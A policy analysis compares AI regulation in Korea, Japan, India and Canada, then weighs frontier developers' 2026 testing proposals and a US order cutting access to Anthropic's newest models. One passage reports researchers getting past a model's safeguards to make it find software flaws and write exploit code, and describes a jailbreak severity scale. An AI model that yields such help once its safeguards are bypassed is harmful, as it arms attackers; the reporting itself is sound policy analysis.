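Park traces this part of the Act partly to SB 1047, a Californian bill that used the same 10^26 threshold and that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. The threshold may therefore not have been chosen to favour Korean developers, even though no Korean model reaches it.

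Park thinks two other groups did most to shape the Act. The ministry wanted authority over a new technology and wanted a law quickly, while civic groups wanted safeguards like the EU's. The ministry had hoped to include a principle that companies could launch AI products first and face regulation later. Civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected in 2023, and parliament eventually removed the principle.

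Korean technology companies such as Naver and the messaging company Kakao welcomed the Act's support for industry but worried about the duties it imposed. Naver had 63% of the Korean search market in 2025, against Google's 30%. Park believes that Korea could depart from the EU's approach partly because such companies had survived American competition, but he doesn't attribute any particular clause to them.

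American companies left a clearer record. The trade group BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, sent the government recommendations in 2021 and again in October 2025. In the 2025 recommendations, it asked the ministry to suspend Articles 31 to 36, which contain nearly all the duties on companies, and to apply the high-impact duties to finished systems, not the models inside them. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry refused the suspension and kept its implementing decree largely as drafted. The delay in fines nevertheless gave companies much of the same relief. The presidential council has since told the ministry to exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact category. That would help Naver as well as OpenAI, and Korean academics, including Park, had asked for similar changes.

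The Korean record shows that American companies lobbied in detail, but not that they wrote the law. Park says that Seoul considered their views carefully because of its alliance and trade with the United States. Small Korean developers have no comparable way to put pressure on the government.

### What Korean startups asked for and got

The ministry's most important decision for small companies came after the law passed, when its guidelines classed businesses that use AI as "users" whom the Act protects. The ministry didn't want to burden every such business. If a startup resells a hiring tool to a large manufacturer, which uses it to reject a job applicant, the manufacturer owes duties to the applicant under the EU's rules. In Korea, the guidelines make the startup responsible to the manufacturer, and the applicant gets little protection.

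Park objects that this moves costs from companies with bargaining power to startups with few resources, although the manufacturer could protect itself by contract. Under the guidelines, a developer should also inform and train the firms that build on its model. Developers of open-weight models can't easily do this because they often don't know who has downloaded them.

Startup Alliance, a Korean organisation that supports startups, surveyed 101 AI startups before the AI Basic Act took effect. Only 2% had a compliance plan and were carrying it out. Another 48.5% didn't know the details and had not prepared, and 48.5% knew of the law but had done too little, according to The Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"*. When asked which provision would restrict them most, 27.7% named safety certification, 23.8% transparency about training data, 17.8% the high-impact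 rules and 15.8% labelling.

The first of these answers needs explaining, because the Act doesn't make certification compulsory. The Ministry of Science and ICT's official list of articles (2026) gives the heading of Article 30 as "support" for verification and certification. Some startups may have misunderstood the law. Others may have expected customers to demand a certificate anyway, and the Act creates similar pressure elsewhere. A company only has to "endeavour" to assess a high-impact product's effect on basic rights, but public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed. A startup that sells to the government may therefore have to pay for an assessment that is formally voluntary.

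The survey measures readiness, not cost, and it covers companies that mostly build products on AI, few of which train large models. The Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* better illustrates fixed compliance costs. It describes a startup employee who handled all of the company's policy work and had 420 pages of rules and guidelines to read, whereas Naver has a legal department for this work.

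In practice, much of the Act doesn't yet apply to these companies. The guidelines limit the high-impact category mostly to fully automated systems, and in January the government said that no Korean service was in it. Companies can ask the ministry to decide whether a product belongs in the category, which takes up to 60 days (Mok, *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, 2026). By September the ministry had received only about ten requests (서울신문, *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과*, 2026). The labelling duty does affect many startups now.

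The startups were also more concerned about funding than regulation. In another Startup Alliance survey, of 101 AI startups in September 2025, 62.4% put investment and finance among their top three government policies, while 48.5% put regulatory reform in their top three and 20.8% put it first. *스타트업이 기대하는 AI 정책 방향* breaks down the results by stage, and they don't fit the simple theory of fixed costs. Two of the 17 youngest companies put regulatory reform first, compared with eight of the 27 that had reached Series B, a later funding round. The groups are small, but the difference makes sense if a rule matters only once a company has a product to sell.

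Startups got some of what they wanted. Hwang Jeonga, a member of parliament, proposed delaying the Act's duties by three years, but her bill failed and companies got the pause in fines instead. 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that since July 2026 public bodies have had to consider AI products first when they buy. The Act also promises special support for small and medium-sized firms. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank that prefers light regulation, criticises the Act for favouring these firms so much that Korea may lack companies large enough to compete abroad.

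That favour does not extend to the Act's duties, which Lee says apply to domestic companies of every size. Money Today's *From AI to entrepreneurial second chances* (2026) reports that Startup Alliance was still asking parliament in September 2026 for rules proportionate to a company's size and actual risk. The ministry is revising its high-impact guidelines and hopes to finish in January 2027. Members of parliament introduced nine amendments to the Act between late June and early August 2026. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes one that would exempt minor edits, such as colour correction, from labelling, and another that would let the state designate high-risk models that threaten national security.

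### Do foreign companies escape?

*Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026) explains that the Act's penalties also cover foreign companies that offer AI services to people in Korea. A small French company that sells an image generator to Koreans has to label its pictures just as a Korean one does. A common complaint in Korea, that the Act binds local companies of every size while most foreign ones escape it, is therefore mostly wrong about the law.

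The size thresholds for foreign companies concern a different duty, which is to appoint a representative in Korea whom the ministry can contact. It applies to a company without a Korean address or office if the company meets any one of these tests:

- worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.8 million) in the previous year
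- an average of at least a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- an earlier fine under the Act

Officials expect the duty to apply to only a handful of companies. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) names OpenAI and Google. BSA wanted the first test to count only revenue from Korean users, but the ministry kept worldwide revenue. The test exempts most smaller foreign developers until they grow, though Mistral could soon exceed the threshold if it meets its sales target.

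The complaint is stronger on enforcement. If a foreign company has no office or representative in Korea, the ministry has nobody there to receive its orders, and a fine of $20,000 is hardly worth pursuing abroad. Korea has had this problem before. Mok recalls a 2009 amendment that made websites check their users' real names. Google turned off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube instead of complying, and Koreans got round the restriction by choosing another country in their settings. Korean websites had to comply until the Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012.

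So far there is no evidence that the AI Basic Act itself is being enforced unequally, because the ministry is hardly enforcing it against anyone. However, the pause also postpones fines for failing to appoint a representative, the one duty that applies only to foreign companies.

### The Korean ministry as promoter and regulator

The Ministry of Science and ICT decides which AI systems are high-impact and gives computing power to the companies that build Korean models. Bae used to lead AI research at LG, as The News International's *South Korea passes world’s first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation* notes, and LG is one of the companies in the national model programme. Ha Jung-woo, the full-time vice-chair of the presidential council, used to lead AI research at Naver.

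Both men joined the government in mid-2025, after the Act had passed, so they can't have influenced its text from office. They could have influenced the decree and the guidelines, which came later. Even so, the ministry dropped two teams from the programme in January 2026 after the first evaluation, including the team from Naver, Ha's former employer.

The conflict is clearer in the state's ambitions than in favours to particular companies. In September 2026 Bae responded to American calls for a slowdown by saying that Korea was in no position to slow its development. In November the presidential council decided that new AI legislation should clarify companies' existing duties before adding more, except for misuse that threatens lives or basic rights. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that the council also set up a team at that meeting to test at least ten combinations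 of Korean models and chips and put AI services into use at five or more sites. Because the council has promised to get Korean models into use, it has a reason not to find them unsafe.

Having one ministry do both jobs also has a practical advantage, since the officials who hand out the chips know which models are getting more capable. A separate safety regulator with a right to the same information would keep that advantage and reduce the conflict. Korea's AI Safety Institute researches risks and helps write guidelines, but the ministry keeps the power to give orders.

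### Japan: a law without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, has no compute threshold and no fines. It tells businesses to try to actively use AI and to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance and advice. A company that ignores the advice risks bad publicity and any penalties under existing laws, such as privacy law. Park calls this approach "soft law" that relies on guidance and international norms.

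Sakana AI and Preferred Networks, an older Tokyo company that develops both chips and language models, had little to oppose in such a law. Neither appears to have campaigned publicly over it the way Mistral did in Europe. Their more visible dealings with the state concern computing power. Sakana and a Preferred Networks subsidiary were in the first group to receive subsidised computing through GENIAC, a programme that Japan's economy ministry started in 2024.

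The text of the Act does not show whether these companies influenced it. They benefit from the lack of duties, but so do OpenAI and Google. The government had its own reason to want a light law, since it worried that Japan was falling behind other countries in developing and using AI.

### India: a permit rule that lasted two weeks

India briefly tried a much stricter approach. On 1 March 2024 its IT ministry told platforms to get government permission before releasing unreliable or under-tested AI models to Indian users. Startup founders protested. Within days Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister in the department, said the advisory applied to large platforms, not startups, and on 15 March the ministry dropped the permission requirement for everyone. Small developers' complaints seem to have had a quicker effect in India than in any of the other three countries. The largest developers also gained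 from the reversal, probably more than startups did, since the ministry had already promised to exempt startups.

The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 take the opposite approach to requiring a permit. Their central position, as quoted by Park, is that existing regulators should govern uses of AI in their own sectors and that India doesn't need a separate AI law at this stage. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". The guidelines carry no penalties, but existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and crime still apply. In February 2026 the government added binding rules for online platforms on labelling AI-made content.

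India's best-known state-backed model builder is Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that works on Indian languages. In April 2025 the government's IndiaAI Mission chose it to build a national language model and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. A single training run using all of the chips for the full six months, at a third of their theoretical speed, would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would exceed the EU's threshold and reach a fifth of Korea's, but passing either threshold has no legal consequences in India.

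Sarvam had no seat on the committee that drafted the guidelines, though a researcher from Microsoft's Indian laboratory did. Sarvam's opinions may have reached the government in other ways, since the IT ministry published the guidelines and also runs the programme that supports the company. But many governments without a company like Sarvam also prefer regulating uses of AI to regulating models, so that preference in the guidelines is weak evidence of Sarvam's influence.

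### Canada: a voluntary code and a law that lapsed

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of a larger privacy bill. AIDA would have regulated "high-impact" systems, a term Korea later borrowed, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue for the worst offences. It left most details to later regulations. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments that added duties for general-purpose systems.

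While parliament considered the bill, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023. Companies that signed promised to assess risks, test for bias, watch for misuse after release and keep humans involved. Developers of systems open to the public made further commitments, including outside audits before release, a description of their training data and a way to detect AI-made content.

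Cohere, BlackBerry, OpenText and Telus signed the code at its launch. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, refused to support it. "We don't need more referees in Canada. We need more builders," he wrote, and he wanted other countries to do the regulating. Shopify was far larger than Cohere at the time, so being smaller can't explain why Lütke was more hostile to the code. Shopify sells software to shops and would mostly use AI in its products, while Cohere was selling AI models to banks and other cautious customers, whom a government code could reassure.

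OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the code's first signatories, so its commitments applied mainly to Canadian companies. It did not apply to foreign developers that chose not to sign. AIDA would have covered foreign companies that did business across Canada's borders, which is one reason a domestic developer might prefer a law to a pledge.

Canada's proposed AI law, AIDA, never passed. In parliamentary hearings on the bill, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft asked for narrower definitions, and civil society groups complained that the government had consulted industry far more than it had consulted them. On 6 January 2025, Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister and parliament was suspended, which ended every unfinished government bill, including AIDA. Lobbying may have slowed the bill, but the immediate cause of its failure was unrelated to AI companies.

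Mark Carney's government, which took office that spring, didn't revive it. Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said in June 2025 that the country had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation and would focus on adoption and economic benefit. Since then, federal policy has consisted mostly of support, and Cohere has received more of it than any other Canadian developer.

### Does Canada's support for Cohere create a conflict of interest?

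The government supports Cohere through the 2024 computing award and the C$1.6 billion share purchase. In August 2025 it also signed an agreement to explore how the public service could use Cohere's products. That autumn Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, joined a federal task force advising on AI strategy, as one of the members responsible for safety and public trust.

The shares come to about 4.5% of Cohere at the round's valuation. If a new safety rule cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose about C$160 million on paper, which is little in a national budget. The political damage could be greater, because a rule that caused Cohere to miss the job and revenue targets attached to the investment would make the government's decision to invest look bad. The government therefore has a reason to keep rules light for Cohere and to write rules that Cohere can meet more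 easily than OpenAI can.

This is a conflict of interest even if nobody acts on it. There is no public evidence so far that the government has changed a rule to benefit Cohere. AIDA lapsed almost two years before the share purchase, and Canada has had few binding AI rules to change in the company's favour. A government might also reasonably ask Pineau, a respected researcher, for advice wherever she worked, and the task force had more than 20 other members.

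AIDA's critics had identified a related weakness in 2023. The bill would have given enforcement to an AI and data commissioner in the industry department, which also promotes Canadian business. If parliament takes up an AI law again, an independent regulator would matter more than it did then, because the state has now invested in one of the companies the law would cover. The government could also let a separate investment body hold the shares, and disclose its meetings with Cohere about rules and contracts.

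The conflict also affects Gomez's argument that the public and governments, not the largest American developers, should write the rules. In Canada, the government that would write them is an investor in Cohere and a potential customer. Just as Cohere objects to rules from OpenAI, OpenAI could fairly object to rules from a government with those ties to Cohere.

### The four countries compared

| | Korea | Japan | India | Canada |
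|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Governance guidelines, November 2025 | Voluntary code, September 2023 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP, plus two other conditions | None | None | None |
| Penalties for AI developers | Up to 30 million won, mostly on hold until at least January 2027 | None under the Act | None under the guidelines | None under the code |
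| Small firms | Same duties as large ones, with special financial support | No separate duties; subsidised computing for chosen developers | No separate duties; subsidised computing for chosen developers | No separate duties; large public investment in Cohere |
| Foreign firms | Same duties as local ones; the larger ones without a Korean office need a representative | Same guidance as local ones | Same guidance as local ones | Free to sign or not |

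All four governments help their domestic developers more through subsidies than through exemptions. Stigler argued that an industry with political power usually doesn't seek subsidies unless the list of recipients can be limited, because rivals would otherwise use up the money. These programmes meet that condition because each government chooses which developers to support. A safety rule that named only foreign companies would be much harder to defend. Subsidies also leave the rules neutral, and none of the four measures gives OpenAI or Google a clear legal advantage over a local company.

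Light rules can leave a government unable to check a developer's safety work, which these comparisons can hide. If an American model caused serious harm in Japan, India or Canada, the government would have no right under these instruments to see the developer's safety tests, and would have to rely on general laws or the company's cooperation. Korean law gives its government that right for the largest systems. But in January 2026 its ministry thought that no system qualified, so at that point Korea was no better able than the others to check what OpenAI or Anthropic had found.

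## June and July 2026: the largest firms propose testing regimes while access to their models is cut

In June and July 2026, the three largest developers each proposed a plan for testing the most capable AI models before release. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June, and Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American standards body. Between the second and third plans, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

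| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The "most capable" models, with no figure given | Developers that pass both a computation test and a money test | Models from any country that reach set scores on benchmarks |
| Who tests | An institute in the US Department of Commerce, plus private auditors | The developer, then an independent evaluator | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
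| Who can block a release | Nobody | A government agency, directly or through a court | The standards body, once its tests become compulsory |
| Who sits on the body | Government officials | Government officials, who take outside advice every year on whom to cover | Mostly independent experts, with industry, government and open-source representatives |

### OpenAI: compulsory tests without a veto

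OpenAI wants Congress to base a national law on the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and then to override state laws on the same risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would test each of the most capable models before release and recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, but it alone would decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

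OpenAI writes that such a law should not lock in today's industry structure or create needless barriers for start-ups. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, replies that OpenAI asserts this protection but does not design it. She calls the audits and tests a "tollbooth" that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. Whether these requirements are fair depends on where the threshold is and who pays for them, and OpenAI specifies neither.

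Her more important objection is to the tests themselves. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with the leading developers, using measurements they supply. Khan argues that whoever defines a benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law that rests on the industry's benchmarks is in effect the industry's law. She proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body. She also points out that only about five companies are at the frontier, so government staff could test their models directly, which might be quicker than building a new profession of private assessors.

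CAISI could not have done much of this in July. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that CAISI's director had resigned after about three months, and that the Trump administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. That replacement suggests Anthropic does not control the government, but political interference would be no better for a foreign developer waiting for a fair test.

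OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier models that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. Suppose CAISI receives three such models in a month and can finish testing only two. If the untested model is Mistral's, Mistral can sell it to American companies once the deadline passes, but can sell it to American agencies only if they accept a test by another country's institute. OpenAI does not say which evaluations would count. It wants audits that several countries would accept, which would save a small developer from paying for the same audit twice. Khan warns that industry would find it easier to shape a single set of standards than several.

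### Anthropic: a power to block, with options

Anthropic asks for stricter duties than OpenAI does. Under its proposal, covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework, a report on each model that is more capable or less protected than its predecessors, and a general risk report every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted reports, use the company's best models and publish its own judgement, including whether the company had redacted too much.

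*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's essay accompanying the framework, compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of American aircraft and argues that the government should be able to block or reverse a release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his plan as an agency with that power from the first day, but the framework is more tentative. It gives lawmakers several options and suggests that they could begin with a lighter version. Under one option, the agency has to sue. Under another, it can act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

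Some details would suit smaller developers. Fines would rise with worldwide revenue, whereas the EU can fine even a small developer of general-purpose models up to €15 million. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could challenge its decisions in court. Anthropic also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund, which would help small companies if each company contributed in proportion to its revenue.

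Other details of Anthropic's framework could hurt smaller developers. The agency could stop a developer from releasing more models until the developer had completed its independent evaluation, yet Anthropic concedes that a mature profession of evaluators does not exist. If the few good evaluators are busy at OpenAI and Google, a newly covered company may have to wait. Unlike the EU code of practice, the framework makes no exception for this case. The agency could also order a company to restrict a model already in use, but a company cannot do this once the model's weights are public.

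### Hassabis: a body that the industry pays for

Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, is funded by their fees and answers to a federal regulator. His AI equivalent would also get most of its money from industry. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he wanted a majority of the board to be independent and hoped the body would be at work before the end of the year.

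The plan had more political support than the other two. Kahn lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its backers, and reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who usually opposes technology regulation, thought it better than direct government control. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that the treasury secretary had helped develop a similar proposal, which the White House was reviewing. Axios reported that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the framework "excellent", although his company had just asked for a government agency.

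FINRA's record gives smaller developers some reason for concern. Whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at the biggest firms, and its former enforcement chief said that some larger brokerages find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than compliance, a calculation that a small brokerage could not make. Kahn also cites a consultancy that found at least 13 firms deserving FINRA's "restricted" label in the first year the label was available, when FINRA had applied it to none. That suggests general leniency more than a bias towards large firms, and leniency would worry people who fear AI more than it would worry Cohere.

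An independent majority on the board would reduce the risk of capture, but the leading developers would still provide most of the funding and would at first help write the tests. Hassabis wants the body to write its own secret tests later, so that developers cannot train for them. The open-source seats might give a company like Mistral some influence. But none of the three plans reserves a place for a foreign developer or a foreign government.

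Kahn notes that a compulsory American test would still bind any developer that wanted American users, including foreign ones. It could also become the world's standard in practice, he adds, much as many countries rely on American decisions about medicines.

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questioned whether developers elsewhere would have any reason to submit to American approval beyond access to the American market, and noted that China had called for a global organisation open to every country. Yoshua Bengio, who also objected, wanted both a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

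Altman suggested a more international approach, an American-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Axios compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries and companies that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. Smaller developers would have the most to fear from this plan if their governments stayed outside the forum.

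### Which smaller developers the plans would cover

Anthropic's is the only one of the three plans with figures that anyone can check. A developer is covered if it meets both of these conditions:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

Anthropic's plan uses the same computation threshold as the EU but adds a financial threshold. A company with a large model and little money would therefore be exempt under the plan, though it has the stricter duties in Europe.

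Mistral probably meets the first condition, because training Mistral Large 2 likely took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its annualised sales were just over $400 million in February. If they climbed steadily to its target of $1 billion in December, its sales for the calendar year would be about $650 million. Mistral would then have been exempt when Anthropic published the plan and covered by the end of the year. It might be covered sooner if its research spending is high enough, but it does not publish that figure, and Anthropic does not say whether the cost of a data centre counts as research spending.

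Cohere is closer to the $500 million revenue threshold. Its recurring revenue grew 165% in the year to September 2026, so it has passed the threshold if it started that year above about $189 million. This is quite possible, since Cohere had $240 million for 2025. It has not disclosed how much text it used to train its largest models, so it is unknown whether it meets the computation test. Black Forest Labs is exempt however large its models are, because its estimated revenue was $96 million a year in August 2025 and the $300 million it raised later that year would not pay for $1 billion of annual research.

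The exemption is real evidence against the view that Anthropic designed its rules to hold back smaller competitors. In June, the rules would probably have applied to none of these three companies. But Mistral and Cohere, which object most loudly, are about to outgrow the exemption, and they would then immediately have all the same duties as OpenAI. Phasing in the duties between, for example, $500 million and $2 billion of revenue would make the change more gradual. The agency could make this adjustment, since Anthropic proposes that it review the criteria at least once a year.

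The money test also weakens safety, because a company that earned $400 million and spent $900 million on research could train a model with ten times the threshold computation and still be exempt from the requirements. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a capability test may eventually make more sense.

Hassabis would base the exemption on capability, so a developer would lose it by improving its models, however much it earned. Mistral would stay exempt while it trailed the leaders if his standards body raised the required scores as fast as they improved, but if the scores stayed fixed, its next models could qualify as frontier after the leaders had moved further ahead. Hassabis told Axios that the "frontier" label would bring prestige, but he does not mention letting a developer with a weaker model volunteer for the tests. Cohere might therefore be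 unable to get a certificate it wanted to show a bank, which is close to what France, Germany and Italy feared from a two-tier law in 2023.

### The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a similar proposal, the FRONTIER Act, in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. Under the bill, private organisations licensed by the government would check developers' safety work. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

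According to PolicyRisk's summary of the thresholds, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting major updates. A "large" developer of such models has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. ArcaMax reported that an earlier draft, from June, used a single test of $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

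The bill's financial thresholds would cover a smaller developer earlier than Anthropic's would, since they are set at $1 billion over three years rather than $1 billion a year. Mistral borrowed about $830 million for one data centre, so if construction counts, it has probably passed the spending threshold or soon will. Cohere's promised spending on Canadian computing comes to roughly $900 million over three years, excluding salaries. However, the bill's computation threshold is ten times as high as Anthropic's, and neither company is known to have trained a model near it. Mistral's chips near Paris could reach it in about 100 days of running continuously.

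| | Anthropic's plan | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Covered by the end of 2026 if it meets its sales target | Exempt until it trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP |
| Cohere | Near the revenue line; computation undisclosed | Probably exempt on computation |
| Black Forest Labs | Exempt on revenue and research spending | Exempt on spending |

A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, could raise the thresholds. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, mentions only increases. Higher thresholds would help smaller developers, since a fixed threshold covers more of them every year, but would serve safety less well if cheaper training also made dangerous models cheaper. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing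 in November.

### The June order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government export-control order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality at once, so it disabled both models for everybody, though CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

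The government's concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

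The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had approved access to Mythos for a set of American organisations on 26 June, but at the end of the month the company was still negotiating access for its other American partners and its international partners. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first. OpenAI released it to the public in July.

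To settle the matter, Anthropic promised the government early access to new models, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate the severity of "jailbreaks", the techniques that get past a model's safeguards. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic invited other developers to join and hoped the scale would become a basis for industry-wide rules. A few large American firms were writing this standard under pressure from their own government, and a smaller company that joined later would be commenting on their draft. An agreed scale would still be useful, since the June order showed what can happen when a company and a government disagree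 about how serious a jailbreak is.

### What the order showed about dependence

Abroad, the order looked like the use of a "kill switch". *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) described panic among politicians over their countries' reliance on American AI. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. Mathilde Velliet of the French institute Ifri told Bergen and Nussbaum (*Trump's Anthropic Crackdown Sets Off AI Alarms for US Allies*) that the order made real a risk that had been on everyone's mind outside the United States.

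Five days after the order, Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, argued that countries which rent AI give up control of their data, security and access. He proposed three tests of sovereignty. A country or company should be able to adapt the model and decide when to update it. It should keep its data at home, on systems no outside company can reach. It should be able to move the system to other computers and keep it running if a supplier shuts down. A model that Anthropic runs on its own servers fails the last test by design, whereas a bank that had installed Cohere's model on its own machines could have kept using it.

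Arthur Mensch had made a similar argument before the order, telling the French parliamentary inquiry that the army should not let Mythos scan its code, because the resulting dependence would be almost impossible to undo. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* adds that the EU was then negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their strongest cybersecurity models. The June order strengthened his argument, since an army relying on Mythos would have lost access to it overnight.

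Mensch also claimed that Mistral's own models could find the vulnerabilities associated with Mythos. If so, France doesn't need Mythos for that work. But criminals could also use a model that finds flaws for an army, so the claim weakens any argument that Mistral's models are too far behind Anthropic's to need the same tests.

The order proves that Washington can and will cut off foreign users without warning. It is weaker evidence of how much damage a cutoff does. The models had been out for three days, so few important systems could have come to depend on them, and foreigners could still use older Claude models or go to a competitor. American customers lost access too. The government also made the decision over Anthropic's objection, so the order is a poor example of a company dictating terms to the world.

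Cohere and Mistral can offer only part of the remedy, because both train their models on chips from Nvidia, an American company whose exports the US government already controls. A customer that runs a model on its own machines is safe from a sudden cut-off, but its supplier could still struggle to build the next model. Both companies also gain from the alarm. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, spoke of a "huge number" of enquiries from businesses and governments in the days after the order, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*.

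Hassabis told Axios that the episode was a wake-up call and that the United States needed something more durable than improvised orders. His plan and Anthropic's would both give companies clearer rules about when the government may stop a model. Neither plan would remove the government's power over exports, so a customer in Paris or Toronto would still be exposed to the same kind of order.

### The lunch at Evian

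On 17 June, while the models were still off, G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies at their summit in Evian, France. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Mensch, Gomez and Alexandr Wang of Meta attended. Other guests included South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung.

Hassabis proposed a standards body led by the United States, working closely with other democracies. Amodei asked the governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Altman told them not to hand their responsibilities to companies like his. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) reports these remarks and interprets the proposal as an attempt to avoid different rules in every country, which would be expensive for companies that sell everywhere.

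Complying with several sets of rules is expensive for smaller developers too, and probably more so relative to their revenue. The year before, Mensch had called Europe's fragmented market the biggest obstacle. A single set of rules would therefore help Mistral if the company had a fair say in it. Amodei's plea came five days after his own government had issued an order that treated foreigners differently from Americans. He had opposed the order, but it made his plea harder to accept.

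French Tech Journal's *AI Pioneer Aidan Gomez Warns Democracies Are Losing the AI Race* reports that Gomez told the leaders the country with the second most powerful language models should be a democracy, and that it currently is not. He wanted several democracies at the top instead of the United States alone. He was arguing for investment in companies like Cohere more than proposing rules. He also said he had found unexpected agreement, including from the Americans, that democracies should adopt AI faster and work together on its harms, such as cyberattacks and dangers to children. By his own account, then, Gomez left Evian without a dispute over who should write the standards, which he took up in September after Amodei called for slower AI development.

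Brookings, an American research institute that receives money from Google and Meta, advised the G7 to accept the companies' offer, but to have governments and civil society help write the standards and to make the standards enforceable. It also wanted them to cover how companies behave in the market, including whether they give others access to computing power and let application developers connect to their models. These additions would do more for smaller developers than anything in the three companies' plans, although Brookings did not ask for smaller developers to have seats.

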